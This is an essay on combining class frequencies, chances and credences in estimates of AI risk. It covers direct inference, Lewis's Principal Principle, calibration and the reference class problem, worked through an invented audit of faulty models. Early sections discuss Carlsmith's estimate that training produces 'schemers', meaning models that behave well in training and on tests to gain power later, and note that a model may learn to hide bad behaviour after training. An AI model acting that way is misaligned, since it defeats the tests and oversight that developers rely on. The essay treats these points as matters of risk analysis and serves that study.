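# Combining class frequencies and single-case probabilities in estimates of AI risk

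## Frequencies, chances and degrees of belief

Estimates of AI risk are usually probabilities. Some come from counting, as when auditors examine a number of AI models and report what share had a particular fault. Others express how confident someone is in a claim about AI, often about systems that nobody has built yet. Both kinds run from 0 to 1 and follow the same arithmetic, so they are easy to combine in one calculation, though it is fairly easy to get a wrong answer that way.

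An estimate in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) shows how the confusion can start. Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that certain training methods would produce a "schemer", his term for a model that understands the process training it and performs well there in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model would be hard to detect because it would also behave well on tests meant to expose its motives.

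Carlsmith's 25% applies to a model that pursues goals coherently, knows its own situation and is somewhat better than human. Its developers must have used the baseline methods of the time, training it first to predict large amounts of data and then with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. Carlsmith also assumed that nobody had strong tools for inspecting a model's internal reasoning. He had built no quantitative model and described himself as "pulling a number from my gut". The 25% is best read as one person's considered view of the methods of 2023.

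Without its footnotes, the 25% figure could mean either that a quarter of the models trained like this scheme or that Carlsmith is 25% confident that such training yields schemers at all. Suppose ten companies each train one model this way. If a quarter of such models scheme, and the outcomes of the training runs are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten is a schemer is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If instead the method produces a schemer either every time or never, and 25% is the confidence that it does so every time, the probability of at least one schemer is 25%, as is the probability that all ten are schemers. For any one of the ten models, both readings give 25%.

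*Scheming AIs* cites a footnote in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, where he explains that his probabilities are subjective levels of confidence and make no claim about frequencies or physical tendencies. His estimate therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of such models scheme. It also leaves open whether ten such models would tend to behave alike or differ, and his arguments support both possibilities. Whether playing along in training protects a model's goals from change is a fairly general question, and the answer might push all ten in the same direction. But he also allows that a training run could happen to land early on the wrong sort of goal and lock it in, which could differ from run to run.

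Two people can give the same probability and still disagree substantially, because their estimates may be for different claims. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, also arrived at about 25%, but for the claim that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete are scheming. That claim concerns one definite group of systems, regardless of how their developers train them.

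### Three kinds of probability

A *class frequency*, or base rate, is the share of a class's members that have some property. If 30 of 200 released models have a given fault, the class frequency is 15%. Two people who count the same class correctly get the same number.

A *chance* is a probability that belongs to a physical process or set-up and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The standard example is radioactive decay. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year.

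A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. One common way to interpret the scale is through betting. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains a credence of 50% as a willingness to bet at odds of 1:1 or better. Someone with a credence of 25% would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) uses slightly different categories: physical probability, personal confidence, and the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Evidential support can serve as a standard for personal confidence. For example, a geologist's confidence that an earthquake is coming is reasonable if it matches how strongly the seismological data support that claim. Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence ever determines a unique probability.

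All of these quantities can obey Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms of probability. The axioms say that probabilities are never negative, that the whole space of possibilities has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two incompatible events happening is the sum of their probabilities. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that length and mass also satisfy these axioms once the total is rescaled to 1. So the fact that a base rate and a credence both fit into a formula is no evidence that they measure the same thing.

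Engineers ran into this problem when they began to estimate the risks of nuclear reactors, whose worst accidents had few or no precedents. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that the two traditional schools were both right but used "probability" for different ideas. They kept "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge, or credence.

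They also showed how a frequency can give a credence its unit of measurement. Suppose someone draws a coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. We can define 0.632 as their degree of confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. If someone then gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, we know they are as confident of that as they would be of drawing one of those 632 coupons. This works even though tomorrow's race will happen only once, and it doesn't require us to assume that the horse is one of a thousand similar horses.

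Kaplan and Garrick thought probability in this sense was needed precisely when data were scarce. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts offer best guesses. He accepts that these may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not always ask for a probability.

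### What the theories hold about a single case

A developer about to release a model wants to know how risky that particular model is. The main theories of probability disagree sharply on whether a question about a single case has a numerical answer.

Frequentists identify probability with relative frequency, which in the simplest version is the share within an actual, finite class. Richard von Mises, the mathematician who gave the theory its best-known form, instead used the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence of similar events. He required the limit to stay the same in any subsequence picked out by a rule that ignores the outcomes. On this account, a single event has no probability. Von Mises used the example of life insurance, where a death rate belongs to the class of insured men of a certain age, and "the probability of death" of one particular man has no meaning.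 Arbital's *Probability interpretations* applies the same reasoning to the American presidential election of 2016, about which a strict frequentist can say nothing rigorous. The theory gives a clear, checkable meaning to every probability it recognises, but it provides no probability for decisions about a single system. This is a smaller problem for an insurer with thousands of policies than for a company with one model to release.

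Propensity theorists hold that a single case can have a probability because a physical set-up has a tendency to produce one outcome or another. Karl Popper attributed this tendency to the conditions that generate an event. If those exact conditions were repeated endlessly, the outcome would occur with a certain limiting frequency, which reflects a propensity already present on each occasion. If the conditions fully determine the outcome, the propensity is 0 or 1. On this view, before a training run there may be a real chance between 0 and 1 that it will produce a schemer, since training usually starts from random weights and takes its data in random order. After the run, the model either schemes or does not, so no intermediate chance remains. A long-standing objection to the theory is that nobody has satisfactorily explained what a propensity is, beyond whatever lies behind stable frequencies.

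On the subjective theory, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed, a probability is a credence, and any proposition can have one, even if the matter is already settled. If someone flips a coin and covers it, an onlooker who has not seen how it landed can still reasonably hold a credence of 50% in heads.

The theory requires credences to be coherent. Someone with a 60% credence that a model schemes and a 60% credence that it does not would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the model schemes and one that pays a dollar if it does not. Only one ticket can pay, so this person would spend $1.20 to get back $1 whether or not the model schemes. Coherence alone is a weak requirement, however. Credences of 1% in scheming and 99% in its absence are coherent, and so are the same numbers reversed. Sensible credences require further principles, including rules that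 tie a credence to a known frequency or chance.

Of the three kinds of probability, only credence is always available for questions about one system. A *single-case probability*, the probability of a statement about one system or event, is therefore a credence unless otherwise stated.

### Two sources of uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem

Risk analysts also sort uncertainty by its source. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from variation in the process itself, such as the roll of a die, and studying a fair die does not remove the uncertainty about the next roll. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the process or its result. For the covered coin, the probability is 50% both before and after the toss, but the uncertainty is mostly aleatory before it and entirely epistemic afterwards, when a look under the hand would remove it.

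In the example of the ten companies, a 25% credence that a model is a schemer could reflect either kind of uncertainty. If runs of the same training method differ by chance, the uncertainty is aleatory, and training more models will produce both schemers and non-schemers. If the analyst doesn't know what the method does in general, the uncertainty is epistemic and shared by all ten models, so reliably learning whether one is a schemer would show whether the other nine are. Most real estimates involve both kinds, which an analyst can represent by spreading credence over several possible values of an unknown rate.

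New evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. It starts from the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is greater than 0.

By the same definition, P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E | H). Put that into the first formula, do the same for the hypothesis that H is false, and divide one result by the other. P(E) cancels, which leaves the theorem in its odds form:

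P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

For example, let H be "the die shows 1", with odds of 1 to 5. Someone truthfully reports that the number is odd. That report is certain if the die shows 1 and has probability 2/5 otherwise, since two of the other five faces are odd. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, so the odds become 2.5 to 5, or 1 to 2, and the probability of a 1 rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

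Bayes' theorem holds for any kind of probability that satisfies the probability axioms. In practice, the likelihoods often come from frequencies, such as how often a test gives a false alarm, while the starting odds are somebody's credence.

### The output probabilities of a language model

Language models add a complication, because they contain probabilities of their own. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Token i, with score zᵢ, gets

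pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. A random draw then picks the next token. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 88%. At temperature 0.5 that rises to 98%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token comes out practically every time.

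The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 make an answer with probability 0.09. The weights, prompt and sampling settings therefore fix a probability for every possible output, and anyone who has all three can compute it. These probabilities are about as close to chances as software gets. The random draw usually comes from a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed can predict the output, so the chance belongs to the set-up described without it. If the model also uses outside tools, such as a web browser, the result depends on what they return, and the weights, prompt and settings no longer fix the whole distribution.

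The chance of a type of behaviour, such as deleting a file without permission, is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that amount to it. There are far too many outputs to add up, so evaluators run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. The result is a *failure rate*, the frequency with which one system fails over a stated set of tasks or a stated time. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* uses the word "scheming" for behaviour measured as a rate across test tasks. The more capable models had higher rates, though with large differences between tasks. A figure of 25% in such a study would mean that the behaviour appeared in a quarter of the runs. Carlsmith's 25% is about whether training produces a schemer, and a schemer in his sense might show nothing suspicious in any of the runs.

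Rates of behaviour are still evidence about what kind of model it is, but the evidence can be weak. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* points out that when visible bad behaviour disappears after training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to hide the behaviour better. Even complete access to the weights does not settle the question. An engineer with that access can compute the next-token probabilities for any prompt she tries, but whether the model is a schemer depends on why it behaves as it does and on what it would do in situations she has not thought to try. Her uncertainty about that is epistemic, and the model's softmax probabilities do not measure it.

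### A running example

In this invented example, auditors examined 20 models, and later investigation confirmed that 2 had a certain fault and 18 did not. A developer is about to release a new model, M. A faulty model misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000, and a sound one never does. The audit flags 80% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones.

| Quantity | Value | Kind of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Audited models that had the fault | 2 in 20 | Class frequency |
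| Tasks on which a faulty model misbehaves | 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate, treated as a chance on each task |
| Tasks on which a sound model misbehaves | 0 | Failure rate |
| Faulty models that the audit flags | 80% | Frequency, used as P(flag given faulty) |
| Sound models that the audit flags | 5% | Frequency, used as P(flag given sound) |

M's weights already determine whether it is faulty or sound. The developer does not know which, and needs a credence that M is faulty. The table does not contain one, since M was not among the 20 models and has not yet been audited.

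## From a frequency in a class to a belief about one member

The developer of M knows that 2 of the 20 audited models had the fault. The usual way to get from that frequency to a credence about M is *direct inference*, which takes the frequency of a property in a class as the credence that one member has it. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and you know nothing else relevant about Flint, you can reasonably put the probability that Flint has fleas at 5%. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors regularly make the same kind of inference.

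### The form of the argument

For M, the argument goes like this:

1. Of the models in class R, 10% have the fault.
2. M is a member of R.
3. The developer knows nothing else about M that bears on whether it has the fault.
4. Therefore, her credence that M has the fault should be 10%.

Thorn treats the frequency and the membership as a defeasible reason for the conclusion, one that further information can defeat, rather than as a deductive proof. In the standard case of defeat, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, the developer learns that M also belongs to a narrower class inside R with a different frequency. If M came from a product line in which 40% of models had the fault, she could no longer rely on the 10%. Choosing between classes is a separate and large problem.

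M was not one of the 20 audited models, so for the membership premise to hold, R has to be a wider class that includes M, such as all models that companies have built in roughly the same way. The 2 in 20 is then a rough estimate of the frequency in R, because 20 is a small sample. The calculations below take this frequency to be 10%.

Even when the frequency in R is certain, it may need correcting. As *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (2021) points out, someone who has already observed some members of a class is no longer sampling at random from all of it. Suppose R contains exactly 1,000 models, of which 100 are faulty. If auditors have checked 20 and found 2 faulty, 98 of the remaining 980 are faulty, which is still 10%. If they have found 3, the remaining share is 97 of 980, or 9.9%. The correction is negligible in a large class but can be decisive in a small one. If R had only 30 members,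 3 of them faulty, and the auditors had already found all 3, M would have to be sound.

Why should the credence equal the frequency, and not just be somewhere near it? One argument is about accuracy. Suppose the developer cannot tell the models in R apart and so gives each of them the same credence v. Her penalty for each model is the squared distance between v and the truth, which is 1 for a faulty model and 0 for a sound one. Her average penalty is

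0.1 × (1 − v)² + 0.9 × v²,

which is smallest at v = 0.1, where it equals 0.09. A credence of 50% would cost her 0.25, and a confident 0% would cost 0.10. The weakness of this argument is that it concerns the whole class, while she is releasing one model. For M alone the best credence is either 0 or 1, but she has no way of knowing which.

### The Principal Principle

The best-known rule of this kind in philosophy starts from a chance instead of a frequency. David Lewis introduced it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) with questions about a coin that someone will toss at noon.

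Suppose you are certain that a particular coin toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. Your credence in heads should obviously be 50%. Now suppose you also know that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it came up heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it come up heads about 90% of the time, but you remain certain that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis says your credence should still be 50%, because these facts matter only as evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of that. But if a fairly reliable witness tells you after the toss that the coin landed heads, your credence should be close to 100%, even if you are still certain that the chance just before the toss was 50%.

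Someone who is unsure of the chance should take an average. In Lewis's example, you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

Lewis summed up these answers in what he called the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x.

C is any reasonable initial credence function, roughly the credences of someone who has not yet learned anything. A is a proposition, such as that the coin falls heads. X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at t.

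Evidence is admissible if it affects credence about the outcome only through credence about the outcome's chance. Lewis had no full definition of admissibility. The definition matters because the principle would never apply if no evidence were admissible and would contradict itself if all evidence were. He suggested that two sorts of evidence are normally admissible. One is history up to time t, including earlier tosses and the coin's physical make-up. The other is information about how chances depend on history, such as that any coin with a certain structure is fair. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly.

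Direct inference gives the developer a 10% credence that M is faulty. A faulty model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on each task. If she were certain that M was faulty, the Principal Principle would make that chance her credence that M will misbehave on its next task, however it had behaved before. Since she is not certain, she can average over the two possibilities, as Lewis did with the coin: 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

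The 10% itself is harder to get from the Principal Principle. M's training is over, and for Lewis anything that has already happened has a chance of 1. The developer could instead consider the chance, just before training, that the run would produce a faulty model. If she knew that this chance was 10% and had learned nothing since about how the run turned out, the principle would give her a credence of 10%. A flag from the audit would then be inadmissible, like the witness's report. But she doesn't know this chance. She has only a count of faulty models, and the statistician Philip Dawid notes in *On Individual Risk* (2018) that the principle gives no guidance on how to compute or estimate a chance.

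The share of training runs that produce a fault can easily differ from each run's chance of producing it. If each of 20 runs independently has a 10% chance of producing the fault, the probability of getting exactly 2 faulty models is only about 29%, and the probability of getting none is about 12%. Lewis used the same point to argue that chance and frequency cannot be the same thing.

Credences that rest on frequencies are also more easily changed by new evidence than credences that rest on single-case probabilities, as *From Chance to Credence* points out. Suppose the developer knows that M belongs to a class of 20 models, exactly 2 of which are faulty. Her credence that M is faulty is 10%. If she then learns that both faulty models are among the other 19, it drops to zero. If she had instead known that each of the 20 runs independently had a 10% chance of going wrong, learning about the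 other 19 would have left her credence at 10%.

### Counting possible worlds

In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) derived direct inference from the more basic assumption that all possible worlds of a given size are equally likely. Their *random-worlds method* discards the worlds that conflict with what an agent knows. The agent's degree of belief in a statement is then the share of the remaining worlds in which the statement is true.

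Suppose there are ten models, exactly one is faulty, and M is one of the ten. Each possible world specifies which model is faulty and which model the name "M" refers to. That makes 10 × 10 = 100 worlds. M is the faulty model in 10 of them, so the degree of belief that M is faulty is 10%.

The full method handles much richer knowledge, which the agent writes down in a logical language that can also express proportions. The expression ‖φ(x) | ψ(x)‖ₓ stands for the proportion of things with property ψ that also have property φ. Proportions are approximate, within some small tolerance τ. Otherwise, "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. For a world with N individuals, the degree of belief in φ given a knowledge base KB is

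Pr(φ | KB) = (number of worlds where φ and KB are both true) / (number of worlds where KB is true).

An agent usually knows only that N is large and τ is small. Bacchus and colleagues therefore let N grow without limit and then let τ shrink to zero. If the limits exist, the result is the degree of belief Pr∞(φ | KB). Taking the limits in the opposite order would turn "approximately 80%" back into "exactly 80%".

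Their direct-inference theorem, for a single individual c, is as follows. Suppose that KB consists of ψ(c) together with other information KB′, and that for all sufficiently small tolerances KB implies

‖φ(x) | ψ(x)‖ₓ ∈ [α, β].

If c appears nowhere in KB′, φ(x) or ψ(x), then

Pr∞(φ(c) | KB) ∈ [α, β],

provided that this degree of belief exists. In words, if all you know about an individual is that it belongs to a certain class, and between α and β of that class have some property, your degree of belief that the individual has it should also lie between α and β. For M, ψ is "belongs to R" and φ is "has the fault". With a frequency of approximately 10%, α and β are both 0.1 and the degree of belief is 10%.

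The ban on mentioning c elsewhere formalizes the premise that the developer knows nothing else relevant about M. It also rules out properties that mention M, such as "has the fault or is M". In a large class, about 10% of models have this property, but M has it by definition, so the right degree of belief that M has it is 100%.

The knowledge base can contain other information as long as it isn't about c. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor knows that a patient called Eric has jaundice and that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. She also knows that at most 5% of all patients have hepatitis, that nearly everyone with jaundice and fever has hepatitis, and that another patient, Tom, has hepatitis. Her degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is still 80%. If she learns that Eric is tall, this theorem no longer applies, because she now knows something about him beyond his jaundice.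 A further theorem lets her ignore such details in many cases.

The method depends on giving all worlds equal weight, which has a serious drawback. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, recalls that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected a similar weighting because it prevents learning from experience. For example, suppose the developer's knowledge base lists the results for the 20 audited models but contains no statement about the frequency in R. Equal weighting treats the fault in each model as a separate toss of a fair coin, so her degree of belief that M is faulty is 50% whatever the audits found.

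Carnap turned to a family of weightings that do allow learning. Williamson objects that this family is too permissive, since a sample frequency of 17% could support any credence from 17% to 50% about the next case. For M, the corresponding range would be 10% to 50%. The random-worlds method therefore supports the step from R to M, but the developer needs another way to get from the 20 audited models to R.

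### Conflicts with other evidence

Williamson also argues that direct inference clashes with standard Bayesian reasoning. On the standard view, a rational person has a single prior probability function P, and her degree of belief in A given evidence E is always the conditional probability P(A | E).

In his example, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough in the next year, and so do 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. Cheesewright is 21. If you know these frequencies but not whether he has tuberculosis, direct inference gives a credence of 17% that he will get a cough. If you learn that he has tuberculosis, it gives 97%. If you learn that he doesn't, the narrowest class he belongs to with a stated frequency is still that of all 21-year-olds, so it seems to give 17% again. But if s is your credence that he has tuberculosis, the probability axioms require

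0.17 = 0.97 × s + 0.17 × (1 − s),

which is true only if s = 0. The three credences are inconsistent unless you were already certain that he didn't have tuberculosis.

The obvious reply is that the last credence is wrong, because if people with tuberculosis cough more than average, people without it must cough less. For example, if 5% of 21-year-olds had tuberculosis, the frequency of coughing among the rest would be (0.17 − 0.05 × 0.97) / 0.95, or about 12.8%.

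Williamson anticipates this reply and imagines a mischief-maker who exploits it. The mischief-maker truthfully tells you that some set of features makes coughs more common and that Cheesewright doesn't have all of them. Such features nearly always exist. By the same reasoning, your credence should now be below 17%, but you have no idea how far below. You could spread your credence over the possible frequencies in all the narrower classes. Williamson objects that almost any final answer would then be permissible, and knowing the frequency would no longer require you to learn from experience.

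This is a bigger problem for a general logic of induction than for a practical estimate. Cheesewright probably also lacks some features that make coughs less common, and a second mischief-maker could tell you so. If you expected both kinds of feature from the start, you have little reason to move far from 17%, though that is a judgement and doesn't follow from the frequency alone.

Wallmann and Williamson (2020), in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, describe a similar conflict for chances. In their example, you know that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and on much weaker evidence you have a credence of 30% that Fred's cancer will return. You then learn that either both will happen or neither will, so you must give them the same credence. Wallmann and Williamson think that shared credence may be above 50%, because a known chance is better evidence than a weakly supported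 opinion.

Standard Bayesian reasoning does not allow it. If you considered the two events independent, your probability that both would happen was 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and your probability that neither would was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The news rules out everything else, so your credence in rain is now exactly 50%. In general, with starting credences of x and y in two independent events, it becomes

xy / [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)].

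Something like this could happen with M. Suppose the developer has a 10% credence that M is faulty, based on the audits, and a 90% credence in an unrelated theory about training, based on little more than instinct. A colleague then proves that M is faulty if and only if the theory is true. The developer's credence that M is faulty rises from 10% to 50%, because her instinct counts for as much as the audits.

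Wallmann and Williamson conclude that degrees of belief should not always follow conditional probabilities. They favour a version of *objective Bayesianism* in which each new body of evidence determines a new probability function, which must respect the known chances and otherwise be as non-committal as possible. On this view, your credence in rain can stay at 70%.

Wallmann and Williamson also consider several defences of the standard view. One is that a credence of 30% about Fred was unreasonable, but subjective Bayesians normally allow a wide range of credences when evidence is thin. Another is that the intuition about staying above 50% is unreliable, since Hart and Titelbaum have argued that learning a "both or neither" statement often has counterintuitive effects. Wallmann and Williamson reply that requiring weak evidence to count for as much as a chance would be even stranger.

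This example probably doesn't refute the standard view. The 50% follows from two credences that the person held, and it looks wrong mainly because 30% was too precise for such weak evidence. If the person had instead given a range of 10% to 60%, which may have been more honest, the formula would give about 21% to 78% for rain. Wallmann and Williamson reply that a subjectivist may still hold a precise 30%. They are right, but that is a reason to be careful about putting a gut feeling into a formula as a single number.

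In an earlier paper, *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015) argued for the stronger claim that Lewis's rule commits people to a version of the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The formula above suggests how such an argument can work. If the "both or neither" news is admissible, your credence in rain has to stay at 70%. The formula gives 70% only if y is 50%, so your credence that Fred's cancer will return would have to be 50%.

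Pettigrew (2017), in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, rejected this conclusion and focused on two conditions about admissibility that the argument depends on. Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021), in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*, defended the conclusion against related concerns from Hart and Titelbaum. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, found problems with taking admissibility to require probabilistic independence. The disagreement is largely about which evidence is admissible, a question that Lewis left open. The disagreement matters little when the developer knows a frequency and nothing else relevant.

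### From groups to individuals, and from individuals to groups

Dawid calls reasoning from a class frequency to a single case "group to individual" inference. A strict frequentist can justify it only if the cases are alike in every relevant respect, which is a demanding assumption for AI models from different companies. Someone who reasons with credences need only assume that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their order or labels doesn't change their joint probability. With coin tosses, for example, the sequence HHTTHTH must be as probable as HTHHTHT, which also has four heads.

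Exchangeable cases need not be identical. An examiner may know that some students are much better than others, but if she has no idea which ones, she can still treat their results as exchangeable. Similarly, the developer can treat M and the audited models as exchangeable if she has no reason to expect the fault in one more than in another.

De Finetti proved in 1937 that if you regard an endless series of cases as exchangeable, you must be certain that the frequency will approach some limit p. If you learned p, you should treat the cases as independent, each with probability p. This justifies direct inference without counting worlds, and it means the developer can learn something about M from the audits. Until she knows p, her credence should be the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. That average could differ somewhat from 10%, since 20 models are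 too few to determine p.

Exchangeability depends on what you know. If the examiner learns that a student, Karl, is unusually bright, the overall failure rate is no longer a good measure of his risk. Even without that information, the examiner may have several reasonable rates to choose from. Karl's risk of failing statistics could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. These rates will usually differ, and neither uses all the information the examiner has. Dawid concludes that no group-to-individual method gives an entirely satisfactory definition of individual risk.

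He then tries the opposite direction, "individual to group". A forecaster gives a probability pₖ for each case k, using any method she likes. Let eₖ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over a large number N of cases, her average probability should be close to the frequency of the event:

(p₁ + … + p_N) / N ≈ (e₁ + … + e_N) / N.

A forecaster has *overall calibration* when her average credence roughly matches the observed frequency. If she gives 200 models an average credence of 10% of being faulty, about 20 should turn out to be faulty. Dawid showed that forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, so a clear failure discredits their probabilities.

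Passing this test proves little, however. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly gives 0% or 100% each day. Checking only the odd-numbered days reveals the first forecaster's error, because it rains on either all of them or none. Dawid's strictest test checks every subset of days that someone could pick out in advance using the forecaster's own information, such as all Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

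If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this strict test, the difference between their probabilities must shrink towards zero as the series continues. Group frequencies therefore nearly determine the individual probabilities, even though the forecasters could start with any numbers. In simple cases, this reduces to direct inference. In Dawid's example, a questionnaire sorts offenders into nine risk categories. A forecaster who knows only an offender's category will pass if, and only if, her probability for each category matches the rate of reoffending in that category.

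The result has limits too. It holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change her probability for M, or for any finite number of models, and still be calibrated. No general procedure guarantees calibration whatever happens. The right probabilities also depend on the information available. Among the models to which one forecaster gives 10%, a better-informed forecaster might give some 2% and others 60%, although these should still average about 10%. Someone who understood M's weights completely might give 0% or 100%. This doesn't make the 10% wrong for a forecaster who has only the audit results.

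Dawid doubts that objective individual risks exist, but he still thinks people can make useful estimates of them. To judge whether a prisoner up for parole will commit a violent act, he would consider everything he knew about the man and about others, and settle on the odds at which he would bet. He would take group rates into account, but his odds could differ from them. Other people should trust his estimate only if his earlier forecasts had passed tests of calibration. He adds that it may be worth using only a few simple characteristics, because forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to get right. A developer with no record of past forecasts would likewise find the 10% figure from the audits easier to defend than a more personal estimate.

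## Choosing among the classes a system belongs to

The 10% credence that M is faulty treats M as one more model like the 20 that auditors examined. But its developer knows more about it than that. She built 4 of the 20 models herself, and M belongs to the newest generation of models, as 6 of the 20 do. Sorted by developer and generation, the counts of faulty models are:

| | Newest generation | Older generations | All |
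|---|---|---|---|
| M's developer | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Other developers | 0 of 5 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 16 |
| All | 0 of 6 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 20 |

Direct inference from all 20 models still gives a 10% probability that M is faulty. Direct inference from the developer's own models gives 25%, and from the newest generation it gives 0%. Since a faulty model misbehaves on 1 task in 1,000, her credence that M will misbehave on its next task could be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 4,000 or zero. M belongs to all three classes, and all three counts are correct. A *reference class* is the class whose frequency someone uses to assign a probability to one of its members. Direct inference alone does not determine which class to use, and this is known as the *reference class problem*.

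Some of the difference between the three frequencies may be luck. If every model independently had a 10% chance of the fault, a group of six would have no faulty models about 53% of the time, and a group of four would have at least one about 34% of the time. More data would reduce the effect of luck, but the three frequencies would probably still differ, because the fault is probably more common in some developers' models and some generations than in others.

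### From Venn to Reichenbach

The English logician John Venn raised the problem in 1866. Every individual has countless properties, and each puts it in another class. In one of Venn's examples, with invented figures, a man of 30 lives in India and has cancer. Of men aged 30, 98 in 100 survive another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India do, and only 20 in 100 people with cancer. Venn advised choosing a class whose members resemble the individual in as many ways as possible, provided the class is still large enough to have a stable frequency.

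Hans Reichenbach proposed a short rule for choosing among classes. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, whose risk of death could be estimated from the figures for men of forty or from those for people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the answer was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics."

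The rule works well when one class lies inside another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. She had used race as her reference class, since most attendants were Black and few members were. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so he belonged to the narrower class of Black men out of uniform, none of whom were attendants.

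"Narrowest" needs limits, though. The narrowest class that contains M is M alone, so its frequency of faults is either 0% or 100%, and the developer doesn't know which. Someone could also construct a class to get the frequency they want, such as M together with every faulty model ever audited. Nearly all of its members are faulty, but that is no evidence about M. As Thorn explains, later theorists mostly excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, roughly those that support generalisation, without fully explaining which properties these are.

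To deal with classes that have only one member, the philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed comparing ranges. If the range of frequencies judged possible for a broader class fits inside the range for a narrower one, the narrower class does not override the broader one. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a university degree, and the share among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Since 25% lies inside that range, you may use it for a southern Californian.

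Kyburg's test gives the developer a reason to use all 20 models. One way to get the ranges is to calculate 95% confidence intervals, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The interval is 1.2% to 31.7% for 2 faults in 20 models, 0.6% to 80.6% for 1 in 4, and 0% to 45.9% for 0 in 6. The first interval fits inside both others, so the two smaller classes are too poorly measured to override the larger one. Thorn argues that Kyburg's test is too permissive in some other cases, but here it gives a sensible result.

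### When two classes overlap

Suppose later audits of hundreds of models establish that 25% of the developer's models and 5% of newest-generation models are faulty. Both classes now have reliable statistics, but neither contains the other, so she cannot use Reichenbach's rule to choose between them. She wants to use their overlap, her own newest-generation models, but M still has only one predecessor there.

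We can infer very little about the overlap from the two frequencies. If she has fixed whatever caused her earlier faults, all her new models may be sound. If the new generation's training methods work badly with her data and she has built only a few of the new models, most of hers could be faulty without raising the rate for the whole generation above 5%. One sound predecessor is weak evidence about whether her new models are sound.

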